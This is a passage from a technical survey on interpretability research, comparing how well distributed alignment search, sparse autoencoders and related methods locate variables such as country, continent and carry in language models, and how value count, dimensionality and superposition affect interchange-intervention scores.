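Having only two values isn't enough to make a variable hard to find. *Interpretability at Scale*, a 2023 paper by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, introduced Boundless DAS and had an early success using it to find true-or-false variables in a large language model. The model was Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained to follow instructions. Alpaca had to say yes only if an item's price was between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

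They compared four accounts of how Alpaca might do this. One has a single true/false variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. Another adds a second variable for whether it is below the upper limit. A third computes the midpoint between the limits and checks how far the price is from it. The fourth stores both limits as one interval. All four give the right answer on every problem, so only swaps inside the model can distinguish them.

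Suppose the base has limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has limits of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The right answer to both is no. But the source's price is above its lower limit, and the base's price is below its upper limit, so copying the source's value for "above the lower limit" into the base should change the base's answer to yes. Copying the source's answer instead would leave it at no.

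The table shows the best interchange intervention accuracy for each account, with the approximate score of a random rotation as the floor. The last column is the share of the range above the floor.

| Account | Values of the swapped variable | Accuracy | Floor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | 2 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Above the lower and below the upper limit | 2 each | 86% | 50% | 72% |
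| Midpoint | many | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Interval | many | 72% | 60% | 30% |

The true/false variable also transferred to new prompts. A subspace trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 worked just as well with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The subspaces for both limits still scored 83% when the instructions asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". These checks matter because DAS could also reach 69% on the same network with random weights, but that score fell to zero on new prompts.

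The true/false variables may have done better because Alpaca uses them or because they have only two values. We can't tell which from this comparison, because both alternatives have many values.

### Comparing lengths in different units

A test from 2026 separates the two explanations better. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One way to answer is to convert both lengths to the same unit. Another is to compare the numbers and the units separately and add the results:

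margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r is the number and s is the size of its unit in metres. The first length is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using base-10 logarithms, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Both procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. Sasaki and colleagues trained DAS on four sets of variables, taking each variable from a different source prompt, and compared the sets on the same pairs of base inputs and target answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, averaged over three layers. The floor is 50%.

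| Variables swapped | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Each length on a common scale | 80.8% |
| Number difference and each unit separately | 80.5% |
| Each number and each unit separately | 77.7% |

With four metric units (mm, cm, m and km), each unit has 4 possible values, while the unit difference has 11. Replacing the difference with the two units lowers the accuracy by almost 9 points, although the two units together contain everything needed to compute the difference. If the number of values decided the outcome, one would expect the opposite.

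Part of the decline may come from combining three sources instead of two, which mixes more vectors. But the lengths on a common scale also need only two sources, and they do no better. The size of the subspace does not explain the advantage either. In a separate test, the difference variables scored highest at all four total sizes, from 256 to 2,048 dimensions. With 512 dimensions per variable, the two difference variables (1,024 dimensions in total) scored higher than the four separate variables (2,048 in total). Random rotations scored close to 50%, as did swaps that exchanged the sources of the two differences.

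The model probably does not use the exact differences. Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple regressions to its preference for one length over the other. The signs of the two differences, which show only whether the first number and the first unit are larger or smaller than the second, explained 82% of the variation, while the exact differences explained 71%. When the lengths were nearly equal, the signs explained 76% and the exact differences 6%. A variable that has thousands of possible values in the researchers' account may therefore act more like one with two or three in the model. Researchers cannot be sure how many values it has until they know what the model computes.

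Addition gives the sharpest contrast between choosing the right variable and choosing one with few values. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* reported a 96.6% success rate for swapping the sum, which has 199 possible values, while the two-valued carry reaches 65% at best, and much of that comes from the sum's tens digit. The sum has an advantage because it is the model's answer, so it has to appear somewhere before the output. Neither side has that advantage in the length comparison, where the better choice of variables scores 8 to 11 points higher. By comparison, RAVEL's Cause scores for a city's continent and country, with 6 and 158 values, differ by less than 6 points in either direction. These figures come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that a low score for a variable with few values is a good reason to try another account of the task before blaming the search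 method. For addition, the obvious candidates are the approximate size of the sum and its last digit.

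## Distributed representation: how many dimensions the values need

Language models almost certainly store a city's country, whereas it is less certain that they store the carry. In Llama2-7B, plain DAS changed the country on 83.8% of prompts about unseen cities. Changing the country without changing anything else is harder, and one proposed reason is that its 158 values take up more of the vector than 2 or 6 values would. Researchers call such a variable distributed, but they use the word for four different situations, only one of which depends directly on the number of values.

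- A variable can be spread over neurons. In the two-neuron network described earlier, the input A lay along a direction that involved both neurons. Such a direction can involve all 4,096 numbers in a vector and still be a single dimension, because the right rotation turns it into one coordinate.
- A variable can be spread over several dimensions. No rotation then reduces it to one coordinate, and a swap needs a subspace with enough dimensions.
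- A variable can be spread over several tokens or layers. A swap at one token and one layer then moves only part of it, however large the subspace.
- A variable can lie along a curve. A linear swap still works if the subspace contains the whole curve and nothing else. It has trouble when other variables share those dimensions.

### Lines, circles and simplexes

Suppose a model represents each value of a variable as its own point in the vector space, called the value's code. Two points always lie on a line, so a variable with two values, such as whether an object is hard or soft, needs only one dimension.

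With more values, the answer depends on how the codes are arranged. Take K codes with the same distance a between any two of them, and subtract the first code from each of the others. This leaves K − 1 difference vectors d, for which

dᵢ · dᵢ = a² and dᵢ · dⱼ = a²/2

The second equation follows from the first because dᵢ − dⱼ also has length a. Vectors with these products are linearly independent, so none of them is a linear combination of the others. The codes therefore need K − 1 dimensions. They form a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. Six continents would need 5 dimensions, and 158 countries would need 157, or 3.8% of the dimensions of a vector with 4,096 numbers.

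Grouping the countries by continent does not by itself reduce this number. Separating the six groups takes 5 dimensions, and separating the countries within them takes another 152, for the same total of 157. The total falls only if some of the same dimensions separate countries within more than one continent.

Codes can need many fewer dimensions if they are not equally far apart. A model could represent each country by eight yes/no properties, which allow 256 combinations. It could also put ordered values on a line and cyclic values on a circle. For each arrangement, the table gives the number of dimensions and the smallest distance between two codes as a percentage of the largest.

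| Arrangement | Dimensions, 6 values | Smallest distance | Dimensions, 158 values | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 5 | 100% | 157 | 100% |
| Yes/no properties | 3 | 58% | 8 | 35% |
| Evenly spaced circle | 2 | 50% | 2 | 2% |
| Evenly spaced line | 1 | 20% | 1 | 0.6% |

A model can in principle read any number of values from a circle. If the output direction for each value points the same way as its code, the right value scores 1 and its neighbours score the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.5 for six values and 0.9992 for 158. The right value still scores highest, but a little noise is enough to change that. Saving dimensions this way therefore makes neighbours easy to confuse, much like middle positions in a long list. Codes without a natural order can also share dimensions, but they interfere with each other.

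### Do larger sets of values need larger subspaces?

In RAVEL, subspaces of 512 or 2,048 dimensions usually worked better than subspaces of 32 or 128. If every attribute formed a simplex, 32 dimensions would be enough for 8 attributes, 128 for another 4 and 512 for another 6. Only an occupation's duty and the four verb attributes would need 2,048. Huang and colleagues do not list the best size for each attribute, so readers cannot check whether the exceptions were the attributes with few values.

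The best subspace size is a compromise between the Cause and Iso scores, not a count of the dimensions that an attribute occupies. A larger subspace copies more of the source entity, and Huang and colleagues found that the Cause score generally rose with size while the Iso score fell. Multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 164. This is close to the 157 that a simplex of countries would need, but it reflects the method's overall results, not its results for country alone. A learned size can be even less informative. For the two-valued carry, Boundless DAS learned a subspace of more than 2,000 dimensions and still failed to transfer the carry's value.

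Huang and colleagues also tested a method that searches for the subspace a linear probe relies on, meaning the dimensions whose removal prevents the probe from predicting the attribute. For attributes that a probe predicts well, 32 or 128 dimensions were usually best. Most of these attributes have few values, which fits the idea that fewer values need fewer dimensions. But the model may not use the same subspace as the probe. A probe predicted the continent with 96% accuracy, yet swapping the subspace found by this method changed the answer for only 21.0% of prompts about unseen cities, compared with 86.4% for plain DAS.

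A shortage of dimensions cannot explain why the country scores lower than the continent on the MIB benchmark. DAS used an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for both variables. In Llama-3.1 that is 512 dimensions, more than three times what a simplex of 158 countries needs.

A direct test would measure the Cause score for subspaces of increasing size. The corners of a simplex vary equally in every direction, so any k of the K − 1 dimensions capture k/(K − 1) of the average squared difference between two codes. For 158 countries, 32 dimensions would capture 20% and 128 would capture 82%. The continent's score should therefore stop rising at about 5 dimensions and the country's at about 157. If the country's score levelled off at 20 dimensions, its codes would not form a simplex.

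### Ninety numbers along one direction

Numbers are the clearest case of many values represented in few dimensions. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes sentences such as "The maximum of 33 and 55 is". The model's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and at layer 13 its vectors for two-digit numbers lie along a curve. Earlier work had found numbers on a helix and weekdays on a circle, so one might expect that swapping one value for another requires the whole curved shape.

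A single direction was enough to change how the model compared two numbers. Suppose the source asks for the maximum of 70 and 55, and the base asks for the maximum of 33 and 55. DAS learned one direction at the first number, and replacing the base vector's component along it with the source's made the model answer 33. The model treated the first number as the larger one but still copied that number from the base prompt. Such swaps succeeded on 94% of held-out pairs, where a swap with no effect would score zero. The component rises roughly with the logarithm of the number. For the 900 three-digit numbers, two separately trained directions scored 86% and 80%.

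The model compares the two numbers in a plane. An attention head copies the size of the first number to the second number's token, where its direction is nearly perpendicular to the second number's. Some MLP neurons then compare the two numbers within limited ranges, and others combine the results into one answer. When Hindupur and colleagues froze 12 of these neurons, swaps in the plane became much less effective.

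However, this task requires only a rough idea of each number. The numbers in a test pair differ by at least ten, and the model only has to determine which is larger, so the direction must preserve their order but need not separate 57 from 58. Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to comparisons of ordered values and note that addition may use more of the curve. The number of dimensions a swap needs thus depends on both how many values the variable has and what the model does with it.

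Even one direction is easy to overfit. With 16 training examples, Hindupur and colleagues got an accuracy of 1.000 in training but 0.688 on held-out pairs, so they used 128 examples. A direction in this model has 3,584 adjustable numbers. A subspace for a simplex of 158 countries in Llama-3.1 would have about 640,000, compared with 4,096 for a two-valued variable in the same model. Because fitting more numbers takes more examples, extra dimensions can make a variable harder to find even when the vector has plenty of room for them.

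### Regions instead of directions

A single set of directions may also be the wrong description. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the vector space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own. They approximate a vector x in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z gives the position along them. The method learns regions and directions without labels. Many small flat regions can together cover a curved surface, and a concept can extend over several of them. In one model, for example, happiness and surprise have their own regions within a neighbourhood of emotions.

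To test this on MIB, Shafran and colleagues trained a mask that selects which centres and local directions to swap. For Gemma-2, they also ran a version that could swap only the centres. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Variable | Value count | Regions, Gemma-2 | Centres only, Gemma-2 | DAS, Gemma-2 | Regions, Llama-3.1 | DAS, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 6 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
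| Language | about 150 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 158 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer position | 4 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The region scores come from the benchmark's validation set and the DAS scores are the published ones, so differences of a point or two mean little. Without the local directions, the score for the answer position falls to 39%, barely above the 33% for doing nothing, while the scores for the city attributes barely fall. A variable with only four values can therefore depend on fine detail within a region, while the continent depends almost entirely on which region the vector is in.

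In Gemma-2, the same method covers about 62% of the range above the floor for the continent but only 18% for the country. The local directions did not help to separate the countries. They should have helped if the regions for different continents were far apart while countries on the same continent shared regions or lay close together, an arrangement that would explain the lower figure for the country and would also save dimensions.

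### Variables spread over several tokens

Enlarging the subspace at one token doesn't help if part of the variable is at another. Hindupur and colleagues found an example when they gave Qwen three numbers. At both the second and third numbers, the model records whether that number is the largest so far. Swapping the size of the first or second number at the third number's token shifted the model's preferences but almost never changed its answer. The model had already compared the first two numbers at an earlier token.

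RAVEL's original experiments covered only the last token of each entity's name. In HyperDAS, the method of Sun and colleagues, the second network chooses the tokens. The standard version allows the source and base tokens to be in different places in the name, while the symmetric version assumes that a variable should be read from and written to the same place. The table gives Cause and Iso scores for Llama3-8B in per cent.

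| Entity type | Multi-task DAS, last token | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average of Cause and Iso | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

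HyperDAS selected more than one token 53% of the time. For cities, both versions clearly beat multi-task DAS. For laureates and occupations, the standard version barely changed the Cause score, so using the wrong token is probably not the main reason those attributes are hard to change. The symmetric version's overall average is less than a point above that of multi-task DAS, so most of the overall gain depends on reading and writing at different positions. For three-token city names, the standard version usually read from the last token and wrote to the second-last.

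HyperDAS also adjusts the subspace, so not all of its gain comes from the choice of tokens. It starts from a 128-dimensional subspace with basis R′ and reflects it along a direction v:

R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv)

The reflection leaves every vector perpendicular to v unchanged, so the subspaces for any two attributes of the same entity type share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. Only the few remaining dimensions or the choice of tokens can therefore separate the country from the language. The second network computes v from both prompts and the attribute description, so it can use a slightly different subspace for each pair of prompts.

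This makes it hard to tell from the verb result how many dimensions the values need. A Cause score of 93.0% with 128 dimensions suggests that 986 verb forms do not need 985 dimensions, but the 128 dimensions are not quite the same each time.

Letting a method combine tokens can also inflate its scores. In one set of experiments on occupations, versions of HyperDAS that could blend the vectors of several tokens had Disentangle scores of about 94%. Some of these versions failed when Sun and colleagues allowed each source token to replace only one base token, because they had learned to build a vector that produced the right output rather than to find where the model stores the attribute.

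### What non-linear training added

The non-linear extensions of DAS in the 2025 competition came in two versions. The simpler one passes the rotated coordinates through the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other first passes them through a small network:

h = GeLU(W₁x), then x̂ = tanh(W₂h)

GeLU is a smooth function that reduces negative numbers to nearly zero. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂. The table gives the best-layer accuracies, in per cent, that Arad and colleagues report for Llama-3.1. A dash means there was no entry.

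| Variable | Value count | DAS | With tanh | With network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 158 | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Language | about 150 | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Continent | 6 | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Answer position | 4 | 91 | – | 94 |
| Carry | 2 | 65 | 65 | – |

The attributes with the most values gained the most. After accounting for the floors, the country's share of the available range rises from 27% to 57% and the continent's from 55% to 71%, so the gap between them shrinks from 28 points to 14. If these gains are genuine, about half of the country's disadvantage in Llama-3.1 came from how DAS searched rather than how the model stores countries.

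These results are not good evidence that the model stores countries along a curve. Arad and colleagues write that the extra network operates only during training. If so, the swap in the final test was linear, as in ordinary DAS, and the non-linear step only helped training find a better subspace. If the same is true of the simpler method, the unchanged score for the carry is also weak evidence against a carry stored on a curve, because no swap in the test followed a curve.

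### A free enough map can fit any algorithm

Using a non-linear map in the test itself creates a more serious problem. In DAS, a swap rotates the vector, exchanges some of the new coordinates and then reverses the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible function can replace the rotation, one can align practically any network with any algorithm for the same task.

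The proof relies on five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. At every layer, different inputs must produce different vectors, and each possible output must be reachable from some vector. The network must solve the task and have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The carry illustrates why this is enough. Because the vector for 17 + 25 differs from the vector for every other problem, a free map can identify the problem, compute the carry and put it in its own coordinate. After a swap sets that coordinate to 0, the reversed map can supply a vector that makes the model answer 32. The swap then succeeds because the map computed the carry, and the model itself may not have one.

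Sutter and colleagues show that such maps can also be learned in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The variable has two values, one for each order of the names. With a flexible map, swaps reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps approached that level only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's own performance more closely, but they too sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

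A linear map may miss a variable that the model stores along a curve, while an unconstrained map may find one that does not exist. Sutter and colleagues, whose title calls this a dilemma, see no principled way to choose how much freedom to allow the map.

### Controls that separate finding from fitting

Held-out examples are a partial safeguard. The flexible maps for Pythia worked on new sentences, including those with new pairs of familiar names, but failed when the names were absent from training. The corresponding test for cities uses unseen cities, as in RAVEL, and a stricter test would hold out whole countries.

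Another check is to run the same search on a model with random weights. A related control, which Sutter and colleagues trace to the literature on probes, measures how well a method can memorise. One could assign every city to an arbitrary country and train the swap to produce that country. A method that succeeds at this can also score well on real countries without finding a country variable in the model. It also helps to report the score for maps of increasing complexity, because a variable that appears only with the most complex map is more likely to be a product of the map than of the model.

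Hindupur and colleagues used several checks that need no second model. When they retrained the direction for the first number from a different starting point, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 for two-digit numbers and 0.82 for three-digit numbers. Two random directions in that space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. They also traced the effect of the swap to particular neurons. At the second number, they found that the direction DAS had learned partly encoded the result of the comparison rather than the number itself, so they replaced that direction with a principal component.

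Arad and colleagues ask for more controls of this kind before anyone treats the competition's gains as discoveries. For the 79% score on country, the two most useful controls would repeat the training, one on a Llama-3.1 with random weights and the other with arbitrary country labels. If both scores are near the 51% floor, ordinary DAS probably missed part of what the model stores about countries.

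## Superposition: interference between features that share dimensions

A simplex of 158 countries needs only 157 of a vector's 4,096 dimensions, but the same vector also holds everything else the model stores about the city and the sentence around it. Many researchers think models fit all this in through superposition, storing more features than the vector has dimensions. The directions of different features then overlap, so changing one feature disturbs others. If a variable with many values occupies many directions, it might be disturbed more and be harder to swap cleanly.

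### More features than dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as a sum. For a vector x with d dimensions,

x = Σ aⱼfⱼ

The sum runs over M features, where M is much larger than d. Each f is the direction of one feature and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any one input. A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the M directions must overlap.

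Superposition is different from distributed representation. A model could give 158 countries 158 perpendicular directions that nothing else uses, and the country variable would then occupy many dimensions without superposition. Three features that lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart, are in superposition even though each is a single direction. No two are perpendicular, so each interferes with the other two.

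The hypothesis in this form goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by Elhage and colleagues. They trained tiny networks to pass a list of features through a layer with fewer dimensions and then recover the list. When most features were usually active, a network kept the most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it kept more features than it had dimensions, for example five in a plane, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Sparsity makes this worthwhile because a feature doesn't interfere with the others while it is inactive. When only one feature is active, the network's output step can also remove the weak false signals that feature causes, by setting small and negative values to zero.

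### How large the interference is

Let u and v be the directions of two features, each of length 1, with overlap ε = u · v. A later layer can read the strength of the second feature by projecting the vector onto v. If an edit adds a times u to the vector, this readout becomes

v · (x + au) = v · x + aε

The edit therefore shifts the second feature's readout by aε, although it was meant to change only the first.

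Two random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If we choose coordinates so that v is the first axis, the overlap is u's first coordinate. The squares of u's coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average because u is random, so each square averages 1/d. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/64, or 0.016. Replacing France with Japan removes one direction and adds another, which shifts an unrelated readout by about √2/64, or 2.2% of the change in the France readout. A single swap between values that each have one direction therefore barely affects unrelated readouts.

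Interference grows with the number of active features. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so K features of strength 1 disturb a readout by about √(K/d). For d = 4,096, the disturbance is about 0.07 with 20 active features, 0.16 with 100 and 0.49 with 1,000. With 4,096 active features, it is as large as the signal.

Training can't reduce the average overlap much below that of random directions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use the Welch bound, a lower limit on how much a set of directions must overlap. For M directions in d dimensions, it implies

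mean squared overlap ≥ (M − d) / (d(M − 1))

Huang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap between that many features cannot be less than 0.0135, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. Training can therefore lower the typical overlap only slightly, but it can determine which features overlap with which.

### From many values to a mixed subspace

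Superposition could explain a low Iso score for a variable with many values. Such a variable needs many directions, and in superposition these overlap with one another and with the directions of other variables. A subspace that contains all of them therefore also contains parts of unrelated features. A swap moves those parts too, so the Iso score should be low.

The first premise holds only for some arrangements, since a model can also encode many values in a few dimensions. Even if it holds, the amount of unrelated content may be small. Suppose that M features spread evenly over d dimensions, and that a subspace of k dimensions contains the n directions of one variable. On average, the part of any other feature's squared length that lies in the subspace is

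share = (kM/d − n) / (M − n)

If such a feature is active on the base input but not on the source input, the swap lowers its readout by about this share. Without superposition, M equals d, and swapping a subspace with k = n does not lower the readouts of the other features. The table gives the share for 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions.

| Variable | Directions | Dimensions in the subspace | Share of an unrelated feature |
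|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 6 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Country | 158 | 158 | 2.9% |
| Continent | 6 | 512 | 12.5% |
| Country | 158 | 512 | 11.6% |

With subspaces of exactly the right size, the country's subspace captures about 27 times as much unrelated content as the continent's, as the argument predicts, but the country's share is only 2.9%, which is unlikely to change many answers. With 512 dimensions, which DAS used for both attributes of cities in Llama-3.1, the two shares are nearly equal. So if features overlap at random, superposition cannot explain why the country scores lower than the continent in that model. It could still explain the gap if the country's directions overlap especially strongly with those of the other attributes in the benchmark.

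A variable's values also exclude one another. A city is in one country, so at most one of the 158 directions should be fully active, and adding more countries to the list does not add active features. Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on the output error that overlaps cause after an edit to one feature. Under simplifying assumptions, it is proportional to

(M − 1) × μ × (Kσ² + δ²)

Here μ is the mean squared overlap, K is the number of active features, σ² is the variance of their strengths and δ is the size of the edit. The number of values the edited variable can take affects this limit only through M, the total number of features. The limit applies to moving one feature along its own direction, whereas a DAS swap replaces everything in a subspace, including the directions of the 156 countries in neither prompt.

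Some overlap may be useful. If the directions for France and Belgium each consist of 0.6 times a shared "Europe" direction and 0.8 times a direction of their own, they overlap by 0.36. Later layers can read the continent from the shared part, which stays the same when one country is swapped for the other. A swap from France to Japan has to change the shared part as well, and RAVEL counts the resulting change of continent as an error. That error would come from the relation between country and continent, not from a shortage of dimensions.

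### Autoencoder features on the city questions

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by learning the directions f and strengths a in the sum above. If superposition were the main obstacle and autoencoders removed it, swapping autoencoder features should work better than swapping neurons. Mueller and colleagues found no advantage. The table gives their best-layer accuracies for the city questions in per cent, with Gemma-2 first and Llama-3.1 second.

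| Variable | Floor | Neurons | Autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 62 | 71 / 80 | 72 / 72 | 85 / 83 |
| Language | 55–57 | 58 / 64 | 59 / 57 | 70 / 70 |
| Country | 51 | 65 / 59 | 56 / 57 | 67 / 64 |

Autoencoder features are one point ahead of neurons in two of the six comparisons and 2 to 9 points behind in the other four. For the country, they cover only 10% to 12% of the range above the floor, while neurons cover 16% to 29%.

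This is weak evidence against superposition, because the autoencoders may have failed to find the model's features. The swap also leaves the base input's reconstruction error in place, so any information about France that the autoencoder misses stays in the vector, and later layers can still use it.

Korznikov and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance in a set of vectors while missing most of the directions that compose them. They built artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, of which 20 were active on average, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the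 most common.

Features interfere more in this test than in a real model's vector. By the formula above, 20 active features disturb a readout by about 0.45 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.07 in 4,096. But the bias towards common features probably matters for attributes with many values. Any one country comes up less often in text than its continent, so an autoencoder is more likely to miss the country's direction, even if interference affects both directions equally.

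### Splitting and absorption

Autoencoders can also divide up a concept in ways that make it hard to swap. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct two of these problems. In feature splitting, a general concept such as mathematics breaks up into separate features for algebra, geometry and so on, so a swap has to move several features instead of one. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive in some cases where it applies because a more specific feature already includes its information. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may stay inactive on the word "short" because that word has its own feature.

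Absorption occurs because autoencoder training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises the total strength of the active features, or limits how many can be active. Suppose that a vector has a general part of length 3 and a perpendicular specific part of length 4. Two separate features have a total strength of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature that points along the sum of the two parts reconstructs the vector equally well with a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even if the model uses two.

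When representing cities, an autoencoder could learn one feature for "France, and therefore Europe" and another for "Europe, except France". Changing the continent of Paris would then require changing its France feature, which would also change its country. Each additional country with its own feature could become another exception to the Europe feature. Continent, which has few values, would then be hard to isolate because country has many. The autoencoder could create this problem even if the model keeps the country and continent directions separate.

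### Attribute scores in 2025 and 2026

Later autoencoders score higher on attribute tests than one might expect from MIB's figures. *SAEBench* adapts RAVEL for autoencoders, using a learned mask to select which features to swap. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) applies this test to an autoencoder that activates more features for more complex texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applies it to a public autoencoder for Gemma-2. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also reports Gemma-2 results, averaged over five training runs. The table gives these scores in per cent, along with those of Korznikov and colleagues. A dash means that only the average is available.

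| Autoencoder | Average of Cause and Iso | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 250,000 training vectors | 62 | 60 | 65 |
| Chanin, public autoencoder | 70.6 | 67.6 | about 74 |
| *Natural gradient flow*, 50 million training tokens | 71.7 | 69.8 | 73.6 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, fully trained | 72 | – | – |
| Korznikov and colleagues, partly random | 73 | – | – |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Chanin ran the test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds and calculated how much scores from two single runs must differ for the difference to be reliable. The threshold is 0.4 points for the average but 7.5 points for the Cause score. The scores also combine attributes with different numbers of values, so they don't show whether the country is harder to localize than the continent.

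The last row is the most informative. Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values throughout training. In one version, the feature directions were random and the network learned only when to activate them. These autoencoders did as well on the attribute test as fully trained ones. With 73,728 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2, a mask can apparently select directions that produce a useful swap even though they are unrelated to the model's own features. A good score therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has undone superposition.

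Jin and colleagues' results fit this interpretation. They added a penalty that discourages an autoencoder from using two features with similar directions for the same concept. In an autoencoder with 65,536 features for Gemma-2, the average overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.33 to 0.10. The same number of random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have an average of about 0.09, so the penalty removed nearly all the overlap beyond chance. The absorption rate fell from 19% to 7%, but the attribute score stayed about the same.

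Either something other than overlap and absorption limited the swaps, or the test is too insensitive to detect the improvement. In both cases, the penalty changed only how the autoencoder described the vectors, and the language model's own features overlapped as much as before.

### Making a model's features overlap less

Miller and colleagues also changed the language model itself. They placed an autoencoder with 65,536 features after layer 13 of Gemma-2, so that everything the later layers received passed through it. They first trained the autoencoder on mathematical problems with a penalty on the squared overlaps between its feature directions. Then they held these directions fixed and fine-tuned the rest of the model. They did this with three strengths of the penalty and once without it.

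To test the result, they found 12 features that each stood for a man's first name, and they put the names into 30 word problems. Whenever the feature for one name, such as Mike, became active, they turned it off and added the feature for another name. The model should then solve the same problem about the new person. Swapping each name for each of the other 11 in all 30 problems gave 3,960 cases.

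The new name appeared in 62.2% of the model's solutions without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, and the model solved about as many problems correctly. The old name nearly always disappeared in both versions. In a smaller test with Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters), a stronger penalty again made the new name appear more often.

The number of names stayed at 12, so this comes close to varying superposition while keeping the value count fixed. The result suggests that overlap between features makes edits less reliable. But with the strongest penalty, the autoencoder also used only about two thirds as many features as it did with no penalty, and each version of the model was fine-tuned separately. Either difference could have contributed to the gain.

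The evidence that edits became more selective is also less clear. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original solution's wording survived the edit, which should rise if side effects become rarer. It was 76.3% without the penalty and 77.3% with the strongest one, but fell to 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties. The edits mainly improved at making the new name appear, which resembles a Cause score more than an Iso score.

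A similar test with five animals instead of 12 names produced a smaller gain, from 90.6% to 93.4%. The difference could mean that superposition does more harm when a variable has more values, but it could also arise because the animal edits had little room to improve or because the two tests used different problems.

### Varying overlap and value count separately

To test whether superposition is why variables with many values are harder to swap, researchers would have to vary both the overlap between features and the number of values. They could train small transformers on invented cities, each with a country and several unrelated attributes. Some models would learn 6 countries and others 158, with the same number of examples per country. Within each group, the number of unrelated attributes would vary but the width of the residual stream would not, so some models would have to represent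 many more features in the same number of dimensions.

If superposition is responsible, the Iso score for the country should fall as the number of unrelated facts rises, and it should fall faster with 158 countries than with 6. If it falls equally in both cases, superposition makes swaps harder in general but doesn't explain the effect of value count. The researchers would also have to check that the overlaps increased, because a small model might fail to learn the additional facts.

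One could test the geometry alone, with less compute, on artificial vectors whose features are known. Chanin uses a set with 16,384 features, many of them arranged in trees in which a feature has four mutually exclusive children, much as a continent has countries. One could vary the number of children and the number of dimensions independently, swap a subspace between two vectors, and measure exactly how much of every other feature moves with it. This set-up has no language model, so it can't show how much interference it takes to change a real model's answer.

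A third option, using existing models, is to apply Miller and colleagues' penalty to Gemma-2 and then run RAVEL's questions about continents and countries on the versions with and without it. A larger gain for countries than for continents would support the superposition explanation, provided that autoencoders with random directions did not show the same gain.

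## Entanglement: attributes that change together

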